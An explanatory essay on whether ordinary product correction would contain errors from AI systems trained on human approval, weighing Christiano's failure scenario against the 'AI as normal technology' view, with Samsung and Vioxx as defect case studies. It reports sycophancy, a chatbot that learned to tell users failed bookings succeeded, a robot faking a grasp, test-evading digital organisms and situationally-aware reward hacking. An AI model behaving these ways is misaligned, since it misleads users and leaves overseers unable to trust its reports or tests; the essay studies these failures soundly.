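# Would ordinary correction contain the errors of AI trained to win approval?

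## What is unplanned approval gaming, and why do some fear catastrophe from it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge from learning to predict text. Developers then train them further to give answers that people find useful, and much of this training relies on human judgments about which answers are good. A person who sees a wrong answer that looks right will usually approve it, and training then makes such answers more common. Unplanned approval gaming is misleading behaviour that training reinforced because people approved of it, without the system intending or planning to mislead anyone.

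Approval gaming is older than chatbots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes software that learned physical tasks from people who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The software had started with random movements and kept whatever won approval, which is enough to explain this behavior. The researchers noticed the problem and added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

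### From ratings to a new model

The standard method of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts with a model that can already answer questions. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and a person marks which is better. People often mark on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce this to a win or a loss.

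People are too slow to judge every answer that training requires. The developer therefore uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts human ratings and can score any answer. In the commonest version the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead about 88%. In the last step, the original model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the output from degenerating.

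In this loop, an answer's truth affects its score only through the person judging it. The reward model can learn to mark down answers that people can tell are false, but a false answer that looks as good to them as a true one earns the same score. Lambert regards some over-optimization as unavoidable in RLHF, because the score is a learned stand-in for what the developer wants, and training will raise the score even where the two differ.

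RLHF is now only one part of the final stage of training a model. In mathematics and coding, developers increasingly reward answers that a program has checked, and AI judges now do some of the judging that people used to do. Approval matters less when a program can check the answer, but it still matters for advice, summaries and the many other questions that no program can settle. Lambert reports that the leading companies guard their human preference data as a competitive asset.

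It also matters whose approval the model is trained on. Raters are paid to judge answers under a contract and detailed instructions. Users give feedback, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while trying to get something done. User feedback is free and plentiful, but it comes from the person who asked the question, who may hold a mistaken belief that a good answer would correct and who sees only what the product displays. One result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new thumbs-up signal among the likely causes of sycophancy in a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days.

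Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on simulated user approval. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, and after training it often told them that the booking had gone through. Because another language model played the users, the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such an answer. It does show that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour without an attacker or a bad instruction. The chatbot had been through safety training and behaved almost faultlessly at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

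### How selection misleads without a planner

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate answers. Of these, 500 are correct, 400 are visibly wrong and 100 are wrong in ways raters miss. The developer keeps the answers the raters approve.

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 500 |
| Visibly wrong | 400 | 0 |
| Wrong in a way raters miss | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |
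| Share that is wrong | 50% | 17% |

The second pile is better than the first, since one answer in six is wrong instead of one in two. But raters could have caught four out of five of the errors in the first pile, and they can catch none in the second. A developer who measures progress with the same raters will record a fall in errors from 40% to zero, when 17% of the answers in the second pile are actually wrong. No one wrote any of these answers in order to fool a rater.

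The example assumes that raters like a convincing wrong answer exactly as much as a correct one. Suppose instead that they prefer the convincing wrong answer, strongly enough that each further round of training doubles the ratio of wrong to correct answers. That ratio then goes from 100:500 to 200:500, 400:500 and 800:500, and the share of wrong answers rises from 17% to 29%, 44% and 62%. The raters would still see no errors. If they prefer the correct answers, the share of hidden errors shrinks with each round.

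Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. Their simplest case is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the system delivers the one with the highest score. Let g be 1 for an answer with some unwanted trait and 0 for an answer without it, and let U be the probability that another answer from the same model would score no higher. Then:

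change in the rate of the trait = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Raising U to a high power shrinks it towards zero for all but the top-scoring answers. The covariance is therefore positive when the trait is over-represented among those answers, and selection then makes the trait more common. A similar formula holds for RLHF itself. It also implies that selection has little to amplify if the model almost never produces the trait to begin with.

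Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On most questions the corrections scored higher on average, even though the questions were built to tempt the model to agree, and best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N replies, made sycophancy rarer as N grew. But on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions the agreeing replies scored higher on average, and the same selection made sycophancy more common.

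### What the absence of a plan changes

"Gaming" and "misleading" usually describe people who know what they are doing, and researchers disagree about how much of that awareness deception requires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systems that systematically attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception by its effects, without reference to mental states. The grasping robot could count as deceptive on the survey's definition but not on the stricter one. The label makes little difference to the person misled, but whether there is a plan behind the fault matters a good deal to anyone trying to correct it.

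In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines AIs that do have a plan. He calls an AI a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer has a reason to behave well on any test it recognises, so the tester learns little from a clean result. A system without a plan does not react to being watched. If a chatbot reports failed bookings as successes because training rewarded such reports, it should do the same when an engineer with access to the booking log runs the conversation. The engineer can count the failures, retrain the model and count again. Carlsmith therefore expects models of this type to respond reasonably well to ordinary tests, provided somebody thinks of the right test and is willing to pay for it. More scrutiny from the same raters would find nothing in the pile of 600 answers, but someone who knows more would find errors.

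*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs, describes an awkward exception. A scientist named Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He moved each new mutant into a separate test environment, measured how fast it replicated there, and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always presented the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, the organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

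These organisms could not plan. They came to behave differently under test because fast replication was selected against inside the test and favored outside it, and their inputs differed between the two. So a system without a plan can react to being watched, but only if training has rewarded it for doing so. Repeatedly retraining a model against one fixed evaluation comes uncomfortably close to providing that reward.

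Behaviour can also vary for reasons unrelated to testing. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of their simulated users susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while answering the others properly. It identified the susceptible users from background text implying that they were gullible or dependent. An engineer posing as a typical customer would have noticed little wrong.

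Approval gaming that arises through selection may become planned as models improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a system uses its knowledge of how it is supervised to exploit errors only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Such a system is planning in the sense that matters for correction, even if its only goal is a good score. The paper adds that when supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they catch, they may teach a model which misbehaviour they miss.

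### From wrong answers to catastrophe

A false booking confirmation is a nuisance, but some people fear that errors like it could end in disaster. Their argument draws heavily on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which divides the danger into two parts. Part I describes a danger that doesn't depend on AI systems seeking influence for themselves, which is the subject of Part II.

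Some goals are easy to measure over short periods, such as whether a voter was persuaded or how many crimes people report. Trial and error works well on these because every attempt gets a score. Whether the voter chose wisely, or whether crime actually fell, is much harder to measure. Institutions therefore pursue the measurable goal, which for a time tracks the real one. In the feared scenario, machine learning lets them try vastly more strategies for improving the measure, until it no longer tracks the real goal. For example, a police force that sets out to reduce complaints eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, whose author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, restates it as the claim that the gap between progress on easily measured goals and progress on other goals is much larger for machine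 learning than for people and the institutions they built.

Christiano grants that people will cope for a while by noticing failures, improving the measures and forbidding the worst abuses. In his scenario, the system then grows too complex for people to work out repairs by reasoning, so they use trial and error for the repairs too, choosing among them by some other result that is easy to measure. His argument depends on this step. If the 1,000 answers were instead 1,000 proposed repairs, reviewers would discard the visibly bad ones but keep both those that work and those that only seem to. Meanwhile, any large reform has to contend with millions of systems optimising for their own measures, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer.

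Christiano presents this as a story. Many readers will recognise its early stages from corporate lobbying, a comparison he draws himself. But the story includes no estimate of how fast the work of repair would grow compared with the means of doing it, which by then would include AI systems. Without that comparison, we can't conclude that what is "harder for human judgment" would be too hard.

In this debate, catastrophe means harm to a whole society or to humanity from which recovery is impossible or very unlikely. A faulty medicine that kills thousands before regulators withdraw it is a disaster but not a catastrophe in this sense, because the society survives and fixes the fault. A catastrophe need not involve mass death. Part I ends with people who have lost any real ability to influence where their society is going, and in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano spoke of changes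 that people can eventually no longer roll back.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that the world would stay long in the condition Part I describes. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano conceded that the phase might be brief, perhaps about a year, but maintained that it was still the last time anyone could have acted. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

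## What does the objection claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Critics of Christiano's scenario usually accept that training on approval produces some misleading answers. They doubt that such answers could add up to a catastrophe, because people notice when a product is faulty and somebody fixes it. Written out as an argument, the objection has five premises:

1. Errors from unplanned approval gaming are local: each does little harm, arises independently of the others and affects only the case in which it occurs.
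2. The errors are visible, which means that someone able to report or repair them will recognise them as errors.
3. Someone with an incentive to repair the errors hears of them.
4. The repairs work.
5. The harm done before repair is bounded, and people can recover from it.

If all five are true, unplanned approval gaming will be a steady source of trouble but won't end in catastrophe.

The chatbot that learned to report failed bookings as successes fits the premises fairly well. If an airline used it, a traveller would arrive at the airport without a ticket and complain. The airline would have to pay for another flight, so it would press the developer for a fix, and engineers could find the fault in the booking log and retrain the model. The traveller would have lost an afternoon. Only the locality premise fits poorly, because every customer talks to the same chatbot and the fault would strand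 many of them in the same week.

How many errors people correct depends on three premises: that they recognise errors, report them and repair them successfully. If people recognise nine errors in ten, report nine in ten of those and successfully repair nine in ten of the reported ones, they correct only 73% of the total. The other two premises, locality and recoverability, limit how much damage the remaining 27% can do.

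The objection therefore doesn't need every condition to be fully met, because one can make up for another. If every error were trivial and affected only the person who received it, it would hardly matter whether anyone found it. If people fixed every error within a minute, even serious errors would be tolerable unless they did something irreversible in that time. To refute the objection, a critic needs errors that not only go unnoticed but also spread, occur together or do lasting damage.

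### Faults do not fight back

The objection is most persuasive when it relies on the absence of a planner. An AI that games approval without planning to would not deliberately evade correction, so its errors would be much like a leaking pipe, which stays where it is while the plumber looks for it.

Under those conditions, even weak scrutiny succeeds if it continues long enough. Suppose a model has 1,000 faults, and each month engineers have a 20% chance of finding and fixing each one. About 69 faults remain after one year and 5 after two. A scheming system could lower that 20% by learning how the engineers search. If the system isn't scheming, each repair should last unless a later change to the model undoes it, and each new test adds to the old ones.

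This calculation assumes that engineers are equally likely to find every fault. Suppose instead that 900 of the faults have the 20% monthly chance of discovery and the other 100 have no chance at all, because nobody involved would recognise them as faults. After two years 104 remain. In both cases, the engineers find around 200 faults in the first month and about one in the twenty-fourth, so they can't tell from their records alone whether the model has 5 faults left or 104.

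The absence of a planner removes a large obstacle to correction, but someone must still be able to recognise the fault. Faults can also change without a planner, as Ofria found with his digital organisms.

### Dantzig's diet

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post from the end of the 2010s, presents an early version of the objection. Its main example is a diet. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best combination of quantities within a set of limits. It works well for planning meals, where the quantities are amounts of food and the limits are nutritional requirements. Dantzig later decided to plan his own meals this way and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended, starting with that evening's supper.

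The recommendation included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods and ran the program again, and it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. Dantzig (1990) recalled the episode in his essay *The Diet Problem*.

According to the post's author, people normally try a powerful new method on everything, quickly notice where it gives silly answers and stop using it there, and this period of experiment rarely causes large-scale harm. The age of algorithms didn't make people forget love, honour and justice, though someone in 1950 might have worried that it would because no one could compute them. The author asks why machine learning should turn out differently, but allows that a sudden jump to general intelligence might be a good answer.

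The diet satisfies four of the five premises about as well as any example could. Dantzig saw at once that nobody can drink 500 gallons of vinegar. He had every reason to object, because he was the person who would have had to drink it. The program also could do nothing until someone bought the food, so the error was caught before it did any harm.

But the repairs never worked. Each time he removed one absurdity, the program produced another, and he came to no harm because he was free to ignore it. Suppose he had kept going until the program produced a diet that looked sensible but lacked a vitamin he had forgotten to require. He might have eaten it for months before falling ill, and then blamed something else. Like the raters who sorted the 1,000 answers, he would have discarded only what looked wrong. A language model trained on approval has been through many such inspections before its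 public release.

The example also depends on the program's role, which was to give advice that the man was free to dismiss as absurd. A system that places orders, sends messages or moves money acts before anyone has read its output, so people can't prevent the harm by noticing that the result is absurd.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest statement of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep control of AI with the kinds of institutions and engineering that they have used for other powerful technologies. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

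Their definition of misalignment covers approval gaming, although that isn't their main subject. They call a system misaligned when it works as designed but the design doesn't match what its developers or users intended. They expect such failures to stay manageable, partly because of how organisations adopt technology. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. In general, a system has to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones, so people discover its faults while mistakes still do little harm.

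This argument works well for robots that steal paperclips. It is weaker for systems that game approval, because the people who decide whether to promote a system often rely on the same judgments it has learned to satisfy. A model that hides failed bookings looks more reliable than one that admits them, at least until someone reads the log. If its supervisors never read it, they will move the wrong model from minor tasks to major ones.

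Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow where mistakes could do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example by estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute much of this delay to safety concerns and regulation, and note that institutions can add restraints after a scare. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, which was followed by new rules that halt trading when prices move too far.

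Where companies do adopt AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect incentives to keep it under control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave, though they concede that this has worked better in transport, where people can trace an accident to a product, than in social media. They also list many ways to limit the damage from a system that nobody fully trusts. An operator can monitor it, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible and make it stop automatically when something goes wrong.

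Two of their exceptions matter a good deal. First, a company may be so dominant that its failure does enormous harm before the market can punish it. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. Second, when many products depend on one model, a weakness in that model affects all of them, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. In both cases, the harm does not stay local. They propose avoiding concentration, which is a policy someone would have to carry out.

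Their later essays go further in this direction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that a long chain of events connects a new AI capability to its effects on society, which gives people many places to intervene. They say that controlling AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But they concede that some of the harms of sycophancy took most observers by surprise. They also concede that they should have stressed resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, for diffuse risks as well as potentially catastrophic ones. The surprise is evidence against quick detection, because people seldom test for a harm they haven't thought of.

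In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan offer computer security as a precedent. The internet enabled new attacks that caused billions of dollars in damage. Society responded by patching software faster, testing it automatically and paying people to report flaws, without needing to restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful, with teenagers able to knock major websites offline, and that governments have so far invested too little in resilience against AI.

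The precedent concerns attackers, so it is only partly relevant to errors that nobody planned. Unplanned errors should be easier to correct in that no attacker is studying the latest patch to find a way around it. But they may also be harder to correct, because they can be less obvious than a worm that brings down a website.

By November 2026 the position had become openly conditional. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their view is more demanding than the simple objection that ordinary correction *will* contain the errors. They predict that it *can*, and list work that governments have mostly not done.

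Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, replied to the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious ones. Two days before they began writing, the social network X had released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abuse. The company briefly took Grok down, and people went on asking it factual questions once it was restored.

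The episode supports both sides. Nobody tested the update properly, so the slow and careful adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe didn't happen. But Grok's fault was so obvious that people recognised it within hours, which makes it very unlike an error that raters miss.

The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without hospital approval. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors reported using AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap is too wide for both surveys to have measured the same thing. Which figure is closer to the truth matters because a doctor who privately consults a chatbot bypasses the staged trials that are supposed to catch its faults early.

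The remaining dispute is mostly about AI that schemes against its overseers. Alexander and colleagues think that monitoring and restricted access will work for early, weaker AI but fail against a far more capable adversary, as ordinary passwords fail against a determined intelligence agency. That may be right about scheming systems, but it mostly doesn't apply to errors that involve no scheming. To judge whether ordinary correction would contain those, we need to know how many errors occur, how many go unnoticed and how long correction takes.

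### The cost of delay

The numbers in the following examples are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody measured them. For an error that people eventually fix:

Harm before repair = uses per day × error rate × harm per error × (detection lag + repair lag)

The detection lag is the time from an error's first appearance until someone who can act recognises it. The repair lag runs from that moment until a working fix is in use. Harm is proportional to both the error rate and the total delay, so a developer can halve it by halving either one.

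Suppose people use a system 100 million times a day and it makes an error once in every 1,000 uses, or 100,000 errors a day. Suppose also that 90% of these are visible, and that developers take three days to notice the faults behind them and one day to fix them. By then the system has made 360,000 visible errors. The other 10% are hidden, meaning that no correction channel recognises them, so they continue at 10,000 a day. They total 360,000 after 36 days and about 18 million after five years.

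| Share of errors that is hidden | Visible errors before the fix | Hidden errors after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360,000 | 18 million |
| 1% | 396,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1% | 399,600 | 180,000 |

The hidden share has to fall to about one error in 460 before hidden and visible errors are equal in number over five years. Faster repair makes little difference. If the developer cut its response time from four days to one, it would prevent 270,000 visible errors, but the hidden tenth would add that many in 27 days. A company can therefore have an excellent record of responding to complaints while most of its errors never lead to one.

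These are counts of errors, and a defender of the objection can fairly reply that total harm matters more. The first row of the table has about 50 hidden errors for every visible one. If a hidden error does, on average, less than a fiftieth of the harm of a visible one, the visible errors still do more damage overall. There is a decent reason to expect something like this, because people investigate when they get badly hurt, and an error that nobody notices may never have mattered.

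The reply fails where harm is delayed, spread thinly or has other plausible causes. Someone who gets slightly bad advice about a pension may lose a large sum over 30 years and blame the markets. So we need to know both what share of errors stays hidden and how harmful those errors are compared with the visible ones.

An unlimited number of errors does not imply unlimited harm either. The harm depends partly on how serious the errors are, and eighteen million poor restaurant recommendations would not threaten a civilisation. People also recover from many mistakes without learning that they made them. Suppose each of the 3.65 million hidden errors a year harms a different person, for two years on average. The number of people suffering from an error at any moment then levels off at 7.3 million. It grows without limit only if the harm is permanent, or if each error makes later errors more likely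 or recovery slower.

Locality matters because the formula gives the total number of failures but not their timing. Imagine 1,000 companies that each rely on an AI system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one company fails per day and the others can help its customers. If all the companies rely on the same model and it fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 fail together about once every three years. The average is one failure a day in both cases. A society that copes easily with the first pattern might not survive the second, at least if the companies run its power grid or banks.

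The safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend affect different parts of this calculation. Trials on minor tasks reduce the number of uses and the harm per error while people look for faults. Monitoring shortens the detection lag, an automatic shutdown shortens the repair lag, and reversible actions make recovery easier. Most of these help only after a person or program detects a problem. An automatic shutdown triggered by complaints, for example, won't respond to an error that pleases customers. Reversible actions and limits on access are more useful against hidden errors, because access limits work even when nobody knows the system is making mistakes.

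### When tests miss a fault

Developers would obviously prefer to find faults before release, and without a planner a system should behave under test much as it does in use. Whether a test finds anything still depends on the tester. Let p be the rate at which the system makes a certain error, q the chance that a tester who sees the error recognises it, and n the number of independent tests. Each test exposes the fault with probability pq, so:

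chance that testing misses the fault = (1 − pq)^n

Suppose an error occurs in each test with probability p = 1/1,000, and testers run n = 3,000 tests. If they recognise the error whenever they see it, the chance of missing it is 5%. If they recognise it one time in ten, the chance rises to 74%, and they would need about 30,000 tests to bring it back to 5%. If they never recognise it, they will miss it however many tests they run.

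A clean result therefore limits pq but gives little information about p alone. After 3,000 tests without a recognised error, a developer can be fairly confident that *recognisable* errors are rarer than one in 1,000. The rate of all errors could be ten times higher if testers catch only a tenth of them.

The formula also overstates the testers' chance of catching the fault, because it treats each tester's chance of recognising the error as independent. Real testers share blind spots. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the developer hired a team with the expertise to recognise the error, and that otherwise nobody on the team can recognise it. Each tester's chance of recognising the error is still one in ten, but the chance of missing the fault rises from 74% to about 90%.

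Narayanan and Kapoor describe failures of both kinds, in which testers either never encountered the error or couldn't recognise it. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Their tests didn't cover the long conversations that caused the problem, so p was close to zero and more tests of the same sort wouldn't have helped.

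The other failure involved a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in the company's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. That was an excellent clue in past records, but it couldn't help warn a doctor who hadn't yet spotted the illness. The tests included plenty of patients with sepsis, but the testers still couldn't see the error because the tool looked accurate on those records.

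In both cases somebody found the fault after release. This supports the objection, because the public can test a system far more thoroughly than any laboratory. In the example of 100 million uses a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 produces 100,000 errors a day. If users recognised and reported only one in 10,000 of these, the developer would receive ten reports a day, which would be enough to expose the fault if someone picked them out of all the other complaints and believed them. But release helps only if at least a few users can recognise the error, and people rely on the system in the meantime.

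### When repair falls behind

So far the examples have treated faults as if developers dealt with each one separately. In practice new versions bring new faults while engineers are still working on the old ones. If faults arrive at a steady rate and engineers keep pace with them, then:

open faults = new faults per year × average years to repair

With 200 new faults a year and an average of six months to repair each, about 100 are open at any time. If faster development doubles the number of new faults to 400 a year, the developer must cut the average repair time to three months to keep the number of open faults at 100. If its engineers can repair only 300 a year, the backlog grows by 100 faults each year, and each fault waits longer than the last.

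Faults that nobody recognises never leave the backlog. If they make up a tenth of the 200 new faults, 20 join it every year. After five years the backlog contains 100 of them, compared with about 90 recognisable faults waiting for repair.

Christiano's scenario needed a comparison between the growth of faults and of the means to repair them, and this formula at least shows what to compare. It also shows why the defenders make an exception for very rapid progress. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintained that the normal-technology view is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Faster AI research could create faults faster than institutions can deal with them. It could also give engineers better tools for finding and repairing faults, so speed alone doesn't determine whether faults will outpace repairs.

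Unsuccessful repairs make all these numbers worse. If each attempt takes two days and half of them fail, the average repair takes four days. A repair that conceals a fault does more damage than one that simply fails. In the system with 90,000 visible and 10,000 hidden errors a day, if a tenth of the fixes only make the errors harder to recognise, the developer sees complaints about all 90,000 stop, but 9,000 of those errors still occur each day, now hidden. The five-year total of hidden errors rises from about 18 million to about 35 million.

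### What the evidence must supply

These examples don't show whether the objection is true, because different inputs would reverse their results. The objection would largely hold if only a tiny share of errors were hidden, or if hidden errors did almost no harm. The answer depends on six quantities that can be estimated only from evidence.

| Quantity | What we need to know |
|---|---|
| Locality | How often errors share a cause, strike many people at once or lead to further errors |
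| Hidden share | What fraction of errors no correction channel recognises, and how harmful those errors are |
| Detection lag | How long it takes before someone who can act recognises an error |
| Repair lag | How long it then takes to put a working fix into use |
| Repair success | How often a fix removes the fault, and how often it only makes the fault harder to see |
| Reversibility | How much of the harm people can undo, and how quickly |

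## How reliably are ordinary product defects caught?

The objection rests on comparing misleading AI to other faulty products, so its strength depends on how well people have dealt with those. Their record is very uneven. Samsung recalled a dangerous phone two weeks after it went on sale, but leaded petrol was on sale somewhere in the world for 98 years. The amount of harm doesn't explain the difference, since the phone caused dozens of known injuries and leaded petrol harmed many millions of people.

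### A phone that caught fire

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 in ten markets on 19 August 2016. Within days, photographs of charred phones appeared on social media, according to Toh's *Samsung Discontinues the Galaxy Note 7 Over Fire Concerns* (2016). On 2 September the company recalled 2.5 million phones, when it knew of 35 cases worldwide, or about one for every 70,000 phones. By mid-September it had received 92 reports of overheating in the United States alone, including 26 of burns, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall notice, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016).

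The detection lag was therefore two weeks at most. Fixing the defect was harder. Samsung handed out replacement phones with different batteries, and on 29 September it announced that more than a million people were using Note 7s with safe batteries. Fortune's *Here’s the Timeline of Samsung’s Galaxy Note 7 Recall Crisis* (2016) then lists the evacuation of a Southwest Airlines plane because of smoke from a Note 7. More replacement phones caught fire, and on 11 October, 39 days after the first recall, Samsung scrapped the model.

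Samsung still didn't know why the phones were burning, so it assigned 700 staff to test 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries. The Next Web's *Samsung blames Note 7 fires on two battery issues* (2017) reports that a design flaw in the original battery bent its electrodes and caused short circuits, and that the replacement batteries, from a second supplier, short-circuited because of a new welding defect.

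This mostly supports the objection. A company can withdraw a product without understanding what is wrong with it, as long as it recognises that something is. Samsung also had a strong financial reason to act, since the failure cost it $5.3 billion in operating profit, according to Fortune's *Samsung Explains Why Its Galaxy Note 7 Smartphones Kept Bursting Into Flames* (2017). The defect was also very easy to notice. Phones hardly ever catch fire, so 35 fires were enough to prompt a recall of 2.5 million phones, and owners needed no expertise to identify the phone as the cause.

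### A painkiller that caused heart attacks

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold mainly for arthritis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999, partly because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2004 that those trials had shown no increased risk of heart attack or stroke.

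The first strong warning came from a trial of about 8,000 patients designed to study stomach problems. In that trial, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis in pain. Without one, the trial could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck maintained that naproxen was preventing them. The FDA added the findings to the drug's label in April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial on colon polyps found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug.

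How much of the delay was detection and how much was repair depends on when the danger counts as recognised. If that was when the worrying trial reached the FDA in June 2000, detection took a year and repair took four. But Merck accepted the danger only in September 2004, and by that standard detection took more than five years and repair took a few days. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled the randomised trials and found that by the end of 2000 patients on Vioxx were having heart attacks at about 2.3 times the rate of patients in the comparison groups. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

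Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, gave the same Senate committee several widely varying estimates of the damage. He worked on drug safety at the FDA and had led a study of patients in California. Its results implied nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, an estimate he called extremely conservative. Applying the risks from Merck's own trials gave 88,000 to 139,000. Another doctor had estimated up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes.

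*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger figure. The polyp trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and over 80 million people took Vioxx, which could mean 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That is probably too high, because patients in the trial took it for far longer than someone who needed it for a bad back.

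The estimates differ so much because nobody can tell which heart attacks the drug caused. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients on Vioxx, one of whom would have a heart attack in an ordinary year. If the drug doubles the risk, the doctor sees two heart attacks instead of one and has no reason to suspect the drug. Across a million such patients, the same doubling adds 10,000 heart attacks a year. Graham asked the senators to picture two to four airliners crashing every week for five years, which people would have noticed.

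Doctors and patients can report suspected drug reactions to their national authorities, which pass the reports to a database run for the World Health Organization (WHO). In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) searched this database for heart attacks blamed on Vioxx. The first report arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's approval. The number of reports became statistically suspicious only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks in the database happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards, having learned of the harm from others.

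Patadia and colleagues counted reports filed as "acute myocardial infarction" or under two rarer terms, so they may have missed some early reports filed simply as "myocardial infarction". Even so, the database gave poor early warning, because the surge in reports came after the withdrawal.

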